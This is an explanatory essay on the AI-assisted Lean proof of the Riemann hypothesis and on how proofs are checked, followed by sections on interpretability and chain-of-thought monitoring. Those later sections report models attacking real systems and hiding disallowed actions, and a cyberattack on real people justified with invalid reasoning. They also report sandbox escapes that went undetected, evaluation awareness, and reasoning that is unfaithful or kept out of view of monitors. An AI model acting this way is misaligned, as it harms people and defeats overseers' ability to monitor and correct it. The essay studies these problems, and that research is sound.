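Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, this puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

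Alpöge posted a four-page note, which doesn't contain the proof, and an archive of 175,187 files in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The archive has 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. Alpöge published no paper, explaining that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and didn't want to post an enormous document nobody could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

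The note didn't help experts much. One of them told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's newsletter on mathematics and AI, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

### What the computers checked

Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The check works whether or not anyone knows what a step is for.

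Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof and answered each of them. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

| Buzzard's question | How people answered it |
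|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement. |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written ones accepted it. |

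Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of these results on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which matters because an author could prove anything by adding a convenient axiom. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the result and found no errors. A false proof would have had to pass several programs that different people wrote in different languages.

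### About twenty lines to read

These programs can establish that the proof proves its stated theorem, but a person has to read the statement to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through that statement clause by clause, along with the statements of a generalisation that Alpöge proved at the same time.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1. The negative even numbers have to be excluded because zeta is zero at −2, −4 and so on.

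The second condition excludes 1, where zeta goes to infinity and so has no value. It is needed because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 at 1. An early version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for that reason alone. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would have been more dangerous, because a machine could then have proved something trivial that was labeled the Riemann hypothesis.

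The twenty lines also depend on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, such as the definition of zeta. The original proof and a later, shorter one use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions and hasn't formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

But readers can ignore definitions that appear only inside the proof. A manuscript by J. L. Nielsen called the proof invalid because some conditions inside it are trivially true. That objection prompted an audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026). A trivial condition in the middle of a proof may be pointless or badly named, but the kernel has still checked that the conclusion follows. A wrong definition of zeta would matter, because it would change the meaning of the conclusion. People therefore had to understand only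 a tiny part of the archive to know what it proved.

### When the certificate comes with an explanation

Machine-written proofs often come with a readable paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean check may provide no evidence about whether the accompanying paper is right.

In one example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

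Similarly, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the two differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and so proves less. A second estimate, for pressure, has a different bound and a substantially different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary human scrutiny.

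They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how hard the task is for a particular paper. The examples are more worrying for a supervisor. If a machine gives her a certified result and a clear explanation, she may learn the explanation and still be wrong about why the result holds, much as the engineer who studied the readable decision tree would have been wrong about the grid network.

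### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and had a computer check them, which nobody could have done by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof was. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read it through and check it. People who accept the four-colour theorem rely on a computer having worked properly, so their reasons are partly empirical, like a physicist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko compared them to imaginary Martian mathematicians who accept results on the word of a genius called Simon.

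Lean weakens the comparison, because Simon's followers had to trust Simon, whereas anyone with a computer could repeat the checks on Alpöge's archive without trusting him or Claude. Georges Gonthier had already made this possible for the four-colour theorem in 2005, when he completed a version of the proof that a small general-purpose kernel could check. Fukui says that the main worry then gradually moved from whether the computation was reliable to whether the formal statement was right. People can survey a short statement, and with more effort a small kernel, even when they can't survey the proof.

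Appel and Haken understood the strategy of their four-colour proof and used a computer to check the cases. But in November 2026, even the person who released the Riemann proof said that he hadn't mastered the argument.

### Two weeks of reading

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with three AI systems as an aid to studying the proof. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about a sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

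The code also shrank quickly. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original archive. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Automatically deleting unused code removed only about 8 percent. But on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. Jay estimates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages at the original ratio of code to text.

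At the end of November, Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, presented a proof of about 700 pages that follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with the reasoning and the drafting, and Liu thanks a reader for finding an error. The Lean certificate doesn't cover this text, so mathematicians will have to check it themselves. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. A day later Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that openly leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.

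The overall strategy is much easier to follow than one would expect from the proof's size. Let R(x) measure how far a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x lies above its expected value. Under some technical conditions, if R(x) stays below x^(β−1) for all large x, then no zero has a real part greater than β. Getting β down to 1/2 requires R(x) to be at most about x^(−1/2). A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side of the line.

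Liu gets this bound by estimating a determinant from above and below. The determinant comes from a family of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. After rescaling, the upper estimate contains the term −mR, where m is the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, and the lower estimate has no such term. The lower estimate can't exceed the upper one, so mR is at most the errors in the two estimates, and R is at most those errors divided by m. The errors grow very slowly, so a chain about √x long gives the x^(−1/2) that the proof needs. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

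Even this sketch lets a reader answer some what-if questions. If the chain had length x^(1/3) and the errors behaved as before, R would be at most about x^(−1/3), and the argument would exclude only zeros with real parts above 2/3. The same reasoning must fail for a chain of length x^(0.6), because it would exclude every zero with a real part above 0.4, and infinitely many zeros have real part 1/2. Some error must therefore become too large when the chain gets too long. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say which one, but the sketch doesn't contain the answer.

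The first readable accounts left gaps in the same part of the proof, the arithmetic that produces the bound on the primes. Rubinstein's hypotheses and Holtz's missing bound both fall in that part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, also locates the difficulty there and treats the passage from the bound to the zeros as well understood.

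There is also some evidence that the method works on other problems. On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, an AI company, independently released extensions to a wider class of zeta functions, using the same determinant strategy but different routes. Applying an idea to a new problem is a demanding test of comprehension, but it isn't clear how much of that work the people did and how much their machines did.

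### Is a proof worth much if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be shareable and intelligible. A mathematician who understands a proof has her own reasons to believe the theorem and, in principle, doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. They think formal proofs that nobody can follow don't give mathematicians this independence, and that mathematicians may need to rethink what they want from a proof.

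The argument is stronger about understanding than about justification. Anyone can rerun the kernel, so believing the theorem requires trusting computers but not anyone's word. Readable proofs aren't always safer. Torres describes a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it on the same day as Alpöge's release. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading the draft for months, but about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people, with the help of AI models, had reported problems in it.

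The Lean check is better evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true than a referee's report would be. Fukui quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. He also recalls that the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, would say only that they were 99 percent certain. Formalisation can also expose gaps in a proof. Fukui had claimed that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he put the argument into Lean, he had to write down an assumption that his manuscript had passed over, and he found that he had never proved it.

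But mathematicians want more than the answer. Terence Tao, whom Torres cites, ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof at the undigested end. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. He argues that mathematicians can't apply the idea of a chain of length √x to another problem until somebody understands why it works. That seems a little too strong now that machines can apply methods too, but it is true of what people can do for themselves. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have given to proofs of open problems.

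Reading a good explanation of a proof isn't always enough to understand it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao warns that a heavily polished AI proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from, because the polishing removes the difficulties that would have made readers think. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a community can be said to "know" a result that none of its members has read.

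*Bernhard Riemann* (2026) quotes a 1991 interview with André Weil, who had proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s. Weil said that he had hoped to prove the hypothesis itself when he was young, and later to read and understand a proof. By then, he said, "I would be quite content just to learn that a proof exists." Knowing that a proof exists is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem, but someone who wants to extend it needs at least to understand a proof.

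### Incomprehensible, or only unread?

On 20 November the proof was incomprehensible in practice to anyone with only a day to read it. Alpöge had released every step, so the proof was never secret, but according to Jay, only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

Much of the difficulty turned out to be length. Within five days, Sernau's compact edition had cut the archive to roughly 1/150 of its length, counting comments and blank lines, while still proving the same theorems. Machine-written proofs generally seem to be longer than necessary. Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much logical tools such as reusable lemmas shorten formal proofs. AI-written proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible compression, compared with 73 percent for Mathlib. The gap was smaller among proofs that used no automated tactics, at 55 percent for AI-written proofs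 and 86 percent for Mathlib.

AI proofs also differ from human proofs in style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* based on which earlier results each proof cited. Proofs from different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. An unfamiliar style makes a proof harder to read, but people can get used to it.

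The Riemann proof is also hard to understand because it spans many fields of mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares it with four other Lean proofs: OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three that people had found, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The paper sorts the proofs' steps into 35 fields and calculates how many fields each proof effectively covers, giving less weight to fields with few steps. The Riemann proof effectively covers 12, the most of the five, and 29 percent of the links between its steps join two different fields.

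Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, warns that he generated the map automatically, and he placed files largely by their names. Some of the breadth may also come from how much background theory had to be built for the archive. Still, the map fits the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's impression, reported by Torres, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of that. A seminar of a dozen specialists might cover it, and mathematicians would then understand the proof collectively before any one of them understood all of it.

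A smaller case from the summer of 2026 suggests that people may later find a simpler explanation for such a proof. An internal version of Claude had proved that more than 67.25 percent of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with one another. The proof was intricate, and it was hard to see why it worked. The number theorist Youness Lamzouri then replaced all of its matrices with a single inequality that Claude hadn't found, which let him apply a known theorem directly (*A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri, 2026).

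The Riemann proof therefore doesn't look like reasoning beyond the human mind, but it is only weak evidence that no such reasoning exists. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new kind of mathematics. People had already invented its concepts and written textbooks on them, and Alpöge had guided the approach. A more capable system might invent concepts that people would have to learn before they could follow its reasoning. People also relied on AI for much of the rewriting and explaining, so they may increasingly need machines to make other machines' work readable.

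A readable proof would explain why a chain of length √x works, but not what happened inside Claude when it suggested that length. Mathematicians don't need to know that, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Few kinds of work are as easy to verify without understanding as a formal proof. The people who wrote Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis published it years earlier, without knowing who would prove it or how. Fukui warns that a statement deserves more scrutiny when whoever wrote the proof also chose the statement. A superintelligence asked to solve a problem that nobody had yet stated precisely would usually be in that position, because it might have to supply the statement as well as the solution.

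Nothing outside mathematics can make a valid proof wrong. The grid engineer could write a formal statement that no line in her simulator will exceed its limit tonight, and a machine might prove it, but the proof would be about the simulator. If the simulator sets a line's limit too high for hot weather, the city may lose power even though every kernel has accepted the proof. In medicine and psychology, Fukui adds, a claim depends on measurements as well as argument, and a proof checker cannot test whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to.

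Mathematicians could also wait for the checks to finish. Nobody had to act on the Riemann hypothesis on the evening of 20 November, and if the checks had failed, mathematicians could have discarded the archive and lost only some computing time. An operator deciding whether to reroute a city's power can't always wait that long, and if her decision causes a blackout, rejecting the proof afterwards won't undo it.

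## Would seeing inside a model make its reasoning understandable?

Mathematicians could ignore what happened inside Claude because a computer could check the proof. Few decisions come with a proof, however. If a system advises doctors to change a patient's dose, they may have to judge the advice partly by how the system arrived at it, so researchers have tried to look inside models to learn how they reach their answers.

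### From numbers to names

Someone with full access to a language model can see its weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, and its activations, the numbers its units produce while it works on a particular text. They can also see its chain of thought, if the model writes one. There are far too many activations to read. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about 459,000 units called neurons, and each produces a new number for every word or part of a word. A 500-word page yields roughly 300 million numbers.

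The simplest way to label a neuron is to collect the texts or pictures that activate it most and see what they have in common. This often failed because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

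To undo the folding, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations by adding up a few entries from a very large dictionary. They then label each entry, or feature, by the texts that activate it. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that turning a feature up by hand changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models had largely the same features.

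These dictionaries leave a lot out. Models usually got much worse at predicting text when researchers replaced their real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that they did only as well as models trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders can also find sensible-looking features in networks with random weights, so a plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that anyone understands the network.

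Changing the activations and watching what happens is a better test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", not "has". When the researchers kept about 200 neurons working and fixed all the others at their average values, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When they fixed those 200 instead, the preference almost disappeared. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer. Someone who can make such changes and predict the results partly understands the mechanism, at least for this task.

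### Addition on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out nearly all of a small network's method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a network with a little over 200,000 weights to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The training data contained the answers for 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those and did badly on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, it rather suddenly began to get the others right too.

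A programmer would write this as one addition and perhaps one subtraction. The network used trigonometry. It works as if on a clock face with 113 hours:

1. It turns each number n into a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πkn/113. The whole number k sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
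3. It gives every possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between the point for a + b and the point for c. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the two points coincide, which happens only for the right answer.
4. It does all this for five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

Using several values of k separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly than using one. With k = 14 alone, 17, the right answer to 50 + 80, scores 1, but the wrong answers 9 and 25 both score 0.998. Each is eight away from 17, and eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost exactly once round the clock. A slight inaccuracy could therefore make the model choose a wrong answer. If all five values count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 score about 1.4.

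Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating waves in the weights and worked out the network's method from them. When they tested this by deleting parts, removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, and removing the others did no harm. They could also see the clock forming in the weights well before the network's answers improved, which nobody could have known from the answers alone.

Before that analysis, the network was opaque but could still be understood, though anyone with a printout of the weights might have called it incomprehensible. Once researchers had found the method it used, a student who knew some trigonometry could learn that method in an afternoon.

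This was a very favourable case, though, because the network had one layer and one task, and the mathematics it needed was already in textbooks. The explanation also doesn't hold for all similar networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks of a slightly different design solve the same problem by averaging the two points instead of multiplying. Someone who had mastered the clock method would give wrong answers to some what-if questions about those networks.

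### Will stronger models share our concepts?

The addition network was easy to explain once people looked inside it, because it used concepts they already had. Researchers disagree about whether the same will be true of systems much more capable than people.

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the best-known reason for optimism, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An engineer who wants to know whether a gas tank will burst can use its temperature, pressure and volume instead of the position of every molecule, because those three quantities carry nearly all the information that matters outside the tank. Wentworth suspects that most of the world can be summarised like this, and that very different minds will settle on the same summaries, including the ones people use.

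If he is right, a superintelligence will probably have our concept of temperature. It is less certain to have our concept of rudeness, which depends on how people react to one another. The hypothesis also gives more reason to expect machines to have our concepts than to expect us to have theirs. People took a long time to separate temperature from heat, and there may be equally natural summaries that nobody has found yet.

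In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related claim that AI models become more alike internally as they improve. For each picture in a captioned set, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with the vision model, although they had learned from text and it had learned from images. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether that should count as strong or weak.

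Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translated the internal vectors of one text model into those of another without giving both models the same text, which could hardly work if the models organised meaning in unrelated ways. Fabian Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that the usual similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still placed the same items close together.

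So different models seem, to some extent, to represent the same things as similar, but this doesn't mean they share concepts with people. These models learned from human writing and photographs, and two models could also converge on a concept that no human has. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, familiar human concepts became harder to find in the deeper layers.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of this kind of research, expected models' concepts to become alien eventually. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his conjecture about how interpretability changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they are too small to express the necessary concepts and use muddled ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts get crisper until about human level. Beyond that, the concepts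 stay crisp but become "quite alien", which makes the models harder to interpret again. Olah's evidence that interpretability improves before human level was that InceptionV1, an image model, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He had no evidence for the later decline, since no model had reached that stage.

Olah's version is milder than the word "alien" suggests. In a comment under Hubinger's post, he speculated that AlphaGo's concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them but would take "more and more effort to understand". On this view, the concepts gradually become incomprehensible in practice. Hubinger thought that supervisors with AI assistance might avoid this decline in understanding altogether. The assistance would help only if the supervisors could then answer the what-if questions themselves.

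Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, was unconvinced even by the optimistic part of the curve. He pointed out that a mind can use simple concepts that are still very hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists have found with people. He added that Go players had learned a lot from strong programs' moves but, as far as he knew, nothing from studying their internals. Schut and colleagues have since taken concepts from inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters, which weakens his second point.

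If machines do have concepts that people lack, people could try naming them, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a new word to a model's vocabulary, then adjust only the numbers that represent that word until including it in a prompt reliably produces the behaviour in question. In their modest examples, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

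In a follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words in plain English, then put each explanation in the prompt to see whether it had the same effect as the word. Some explanations worked even though a human reader would see no connection, and the researchers called these machine-only synonyms. So a new word can let people control a behaviour without understanding the concept, much as the engineer could ask her grid system for less "brittle" layouts and still not recognise one. To show that people had learned a machine's concept, researchers would have to test them on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did.

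### How far single neurons can be understood

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and that neurons are mostly understandable. The standard example of that evidence was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, though the improvement came from a better design rather than a bigger model.

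Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

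These findings warrant some caution, partly because Cammarata worked on both Goodfire studies. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises one result, in which removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. But a small increase in error can hide a large loss of ability, as Bushnaq had argued about autoencoders. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

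A researcher with a correct label for every neuron would know what each one responds to, but she would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one decision. Arora and colleagues traced a choice of verb through 200 neurons, though nobody has traced how a model produces something as complex as a business plan.

### From mechanism to text

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make complete explanation their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team, including Nanda, who had earlier reverse-engineered the addition network, had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand neural networks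 fully.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents. Models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now wants results that help safety work within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanism had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working.

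*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, made of two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in English. The other receives only that description and has to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out too much earns a lower reward.

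The method has already revealed things missing from the models' own text. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its text didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. One independent tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

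This is close to the translator that Rost thought might turn incomprehensible reasoning into merely opaque reasoning. Unlike most explanations, it has a built-in test of faithfulness, but a machine reads the descriptions in that test. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or for making sense to people, and Hewitt's machine-only synonyms show how a text could inform a model and mislead a person. If a model had a concept with no human equivalent, the translator might well describe it with the nearest English words, and a supervisor reading the description would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Poor reconstruction would be a warning, but only if somebody checked it.

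Finding a concept inside a model is also easier than showing how it affected the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with such tools go through transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge then scored each one. In 43 percent of them, the judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. The obvious way to find out would be to suppress the concept and see what the model does instead. Anthropic runs monitors based on translation tools in its products but, according to Lindsey, doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

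### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is written in words, so reading it takes no special tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also called this opportunity for oversight fragile, because later decisions about how to build and train models could destroy it.

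A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and checking how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have related problems.

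In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid arguments for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A reader of its reasoning would have found a clear explanation for the attack, but it is doubtful that this was the real one. Other companies' models gave similar results.

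A model's written reasoning can also be unreadable. In 2025, testers found passages in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 that repeated words such as "marinade" and "illusions" in ways that didn't fit their ordinary meanings. It isn't clear whether those words helped the model reason or were noise.

A more general worry is that models may not need to write out their reasoning. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it has usually had to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem. AISI measured how far this still holds with mathematics problems, graded by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes.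 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI on 2 December, warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

The minutes measure how hard the problems are for a student, not how long the model took, and competition mathematics may not be typical. Still, models now seem able to do a fair amount of planning that does not appear in the text.

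AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of both trends. It found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that further training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

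Watching actions alone may be a poor substitute for reading the text. In another AISI experiment, a monitor saw only what models did in a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

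The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text carries information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitoring improved in all three. Text that helps a monitor predict the output may still not give the model's reasons, but it is much better than text that doesn't help the monitor.

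All of this describes opacity, meaning reasoning that people can't see. When GPT-6 Astra solves a problem without showing its working, a person could probably follow the working if she had it, because a competition student can solve the same problem.

### After the tools have worked

Even if interpretability succeeded completely, the result could take one person years to read. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped that researchers could turn a network back into code that was faithful to the model and that people could understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. The kernel has about 40 million lines, which would take one person about 19 years to read at five seconds a line and eight hours a day.

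People do manage the kernel, because thousands of programmers each look after a part of it and most of it changes slowly. They also wrote it, using shared concepts and names they chose. Researchers who recovered code from a very capable model would have to supply the names themselves. Some parts of that code might not express any idea a person could recognise, which also seems to be true of Bourzutschky's 584-move chess win.

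A supervisor rarely needs to understand the whole program. A doctor who gets a model's advice about a dose mainly wants to know whether it depended on the patient's kidney function or on a typing error in the patient's records. Tools that find and alter named concepts in the model may soon let her check. They are much less likely to help if the advice depended on a pattern across hundreds of measurements that no doctor has a word for. She could see exactly which measurements mattered and still not know whether the pattern was a good reason to change the dose.

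## Can people check what they cannot follow?

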